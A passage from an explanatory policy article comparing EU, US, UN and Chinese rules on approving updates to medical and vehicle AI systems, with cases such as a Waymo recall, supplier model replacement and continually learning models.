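In the meantime, EU medical device law governs changes to medical AI, and it will continue to apply alongside the Act. Afdideh and colleagues say no EU instrument is equivalent to the American change plan.

Under the amended Act, a company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements. A significant change to the design ends this exemption. The recital that explains the rule does not mention retraining, so it is unclear whether new parameters count as a significant design change. This gives companies a reason not to fix a known weakness in an older product, because the fix might subject it to all the Act's requirements at once.

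The amendment also moved machinery out of the Act's main rules. Driverless warehouse trucks like those in the hazard analysis will fall mostly under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027 and has its own definition of substantial modification. The Commission must add AI requirements to that regulation, and these must apply by August 2028. Cars are also mostly covered by their own approval rules instead of the Act's high-risk requirements.

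### Vehicle updates before and after release

UN Regulation No. 156, adopted in 2020 and applied by the EU and Japan among others, requires approval of both the vehicle and the process for updating its software. An authority first certifies that the carmaker has a sound system for managing updates. The carmaker must then assess and record whether each update affects any part of the vehicle that needed official approval. If it does, the carmaker must go back to the approval authority before releasing the update. If an installation fails, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous software or enter a safe state.

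This gives the carmaker a clear duty to check whether a change affects the approval, but the result depends on the approval tests. A retrained pedestrian detector might still pass a standard braking test in good light but miss people on wet roads at dusk. The carmaker could then conclude that the approval was unaffected.

China relies more on checks of individual updates. A February 2025 notice from its industry ministry and market regulator requires carmakers to file over-the-air updates with the ministry before sending them out. If an update changes the vehicle's approved technical parameters, the carmaker must have the approval changed first. The notice is also meant to stop carmakers from using updates to hide defects. In April 2025, the ministry told carmakers to test changes to driver assistance thoroughly and get approval before installing them on customers' cars. A mandatory national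 standard for vehicle software updates took effect in January 2026.

The United States has no comparable federal approval. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet safety standards and can generally update the software when they like. If a safety defect emerges, they must report it and remedy it through a recall.

NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) shows how quickly a company can act when it doesn't need approval for an update. On faster roads, Waymo's cars could slow down and then drive into standing water. By 20 April 2026, all 3,791 affected vehicles had an interim update with new maps and tighter weather limits. Waymo's defect report is dated 1 May, and NHTSA acknowledged it on 11 May, when the permanent remedy was still under development. If Waymo had needed approval for the interim update, the cars might have driven under the old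 limits during those weeks.

Nobody outside the company has to examine an update before it reaches the road. Waymo's school-bus recall, for example, began only after its cars had driven past stopped buses. NHTSA requires eight quarterly reports and three annual ones after a recall, which help it follow the repair but don't help it prevent the next defect.

### An X-ray update that the AI maker did not make

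In the Scottish breast-screening study, a software update to the X-ray machines sharply raised the AI's recall rate, although nobody had changed the AI. In such a case, the maker of the X-ray machine must check whether the update needs approval as a change to its own device, but it may not know which AI products read the images.

Under the US rules, the AI maker has changed nothing, so it has no change to submit. If it learns of the problem and wants to set a new threshold, a plan like the one above would let it do so without a new application, but the plan does not help it find out about the update.

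The EU definition covers "a change to an AI system", but does not make clear whether a change in the system's input qualifies. CERRE describes a similar problem with four linked hospital systems. The maker of the first, which estimates the risk of surgery, recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance. A second system uses those estimates to set its alarms for patients on the ward, so it may perform worse after the recalibration even though its maker has not changed it. Neither product has necessarily undergone a substantial modification. The Act requires providers to monitor their systems after sale and hospitals to monitor the systems they use, but it is less clear who must reassess the combination.

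### A language model that the supplier replaces

Suppose a company sells a high-risk product built on another firm's language model, and that firm replaces the model without telling anyone. CERRE says that whether the replacement is a substantial modification depends on whether it was among the changes anticipated in the first assessment. If it wasn't, the product needs a new assessment, but the company may not know that the model has changed.

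The amended Act requires the provider and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This duty covers suppliers of general-purpose models, including models released under a free and open-source licence. A careful provider would ask for notice before every model change, but the Act does not explicitly require such notice. CERRE finds no direct duty for third parties to notify the original provider when they modify a system.

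A third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. Read literally, this rule could cover a supplier that replaces the model for thousands of customers at once, though the supplier might argue that it modified its own model and not their systems.

For US medical devices, the manufacturer is responsible for the parts it buys. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated an international standard that calls for suppliers to agree in writing, where applicable, to notify the manufacturer of relevant changes. A manufacturer that can't get such an agreement could insist on a fixed model version or choose another supplier.

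### A model that keeps learning

Continual learning is the one case EU lawmakers addressed directly. Suppose a provider's first assessment allows a sepsis alarm to adjust itself as long as its sensitivity stays between 80% and 90%. A move from 84% to 82% is not a substantial modification, but a fall to 75% could be, and the provider would have to act.

The limits are useful only if the measurements are accurate. If the alarm's successes distort the records, the model could appear to stay within its limits while missing patients in danger.

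A US change plan can also cover automatic updates, but such updates remain rare. Afdideh and colleagues report that manufacturers generally lock their models after authorisation. The UN vehicle rules define an update as a package that brings software to a new version. That definition is a poor fit for a model that changes a little on every journey.

The table applies the three cases to each set of rules. For vehicles, the first case is a camera supplier updating the camera's own software.

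| Rules | Sensor software changes | Supplier replaces the model | Model keeps learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | X-ray maker for its own device; unclear who must test the AI | Device manufacturer | Device manufacturer, through a plan or a new application |
| EU AI Act, from 2027–28 | Unclear; provider and user must monitor | Provider, though the supplier's role is unclear | Provider, if changes exceed those foreseen |
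| UN vehicle rules | Carmaker | Carmaker | Unclear |
| China's update rules | Carmaker | Carmaker | Unclear |
| US vehicle recalls | Manufacturer, once it finds a safety defect | Manufacturer, once it finds a safety defect | Manufacturer, once it finds a safety defect |

Vehicle law is clearer in the first two columns because one company is responsible for the whole car. A hospital assembles its own system from several companies' products, and no manufacturer approves the result.

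### Approving each change or approving the process

The argument for requiring approval of every change is that the alternatives are weak. Without outside approval, the company that wants to release an update also decides whether it is safe, and its tests can miss serious faults, as Waymo's and OpenAI's did. Monitoring after release may not catch what the tests missed. According to Afdideh and colleagues, Babic and colleagues reviewed 943 reports about 823 AI devices in the FDA's database of adverse events and judged the system "insufficient for properly assessing the safety and effectiveness" of such devices. A gradual loss of accuracy is not an adverse event, so it does not lead to a report.

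This evidence shows that regulators can't count on learning about a bad update later, but it doesn't show that they would have spotted the fault beforehand. A reviewer given Waymo's test results for August 2025 might have seen better predictions and no sign of trouble with school buses.

Supporters of approving the process point to the harm from delaying updates. Over 1,500 AI devices had US authorisation by June 2026, and most stay locked while patients and equipment change. CERRE warns that a broad definition of substantial modification would discourage companies from improving their systems. CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series containing its paper, and such companies would benefit from a narrow definition. The number of locked devices is also ambiguous evidence, since manufacturers may lock a model because retraining is expensive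 or risky, whatever the law requires.

Whether requiring approval for updates reduces failures depends partly on how long approval takes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an average update prevents ten dangerous failures a month and that approval takes four months. The delay allows 40 failures that the update would have prevented. Suppose also that one update in ten contains a fault that would cause 360 failures, and that reviewers catch half of these faults. Review then prevents an average of 18 failures per update, fewer than the delay allows. If approval took one month, the delay would allow only ten failures and review would be worthwhile. Review prevents as many failures as the delay allows when approval takes just under two months.

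Nobody has published the real figures, most importantly the share of bad updates that reviewers would catch. Without them, approving the process is easier to defend for changes that a company can describe and test in advance, such as a new threshold for each version of X-ray software. It is much harder to defend for a new group of patients or a new purpose, because the company can't yet know which tests matter.

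Approving the process also requires a safeguard against small changes that each stay within the rules but together amount to a substantial modification. CERRE suggests that regulators could check for this periodically. Companies would lose some of the time that the exemption saves them, but the checks would compare the current system with the one that was assessed.
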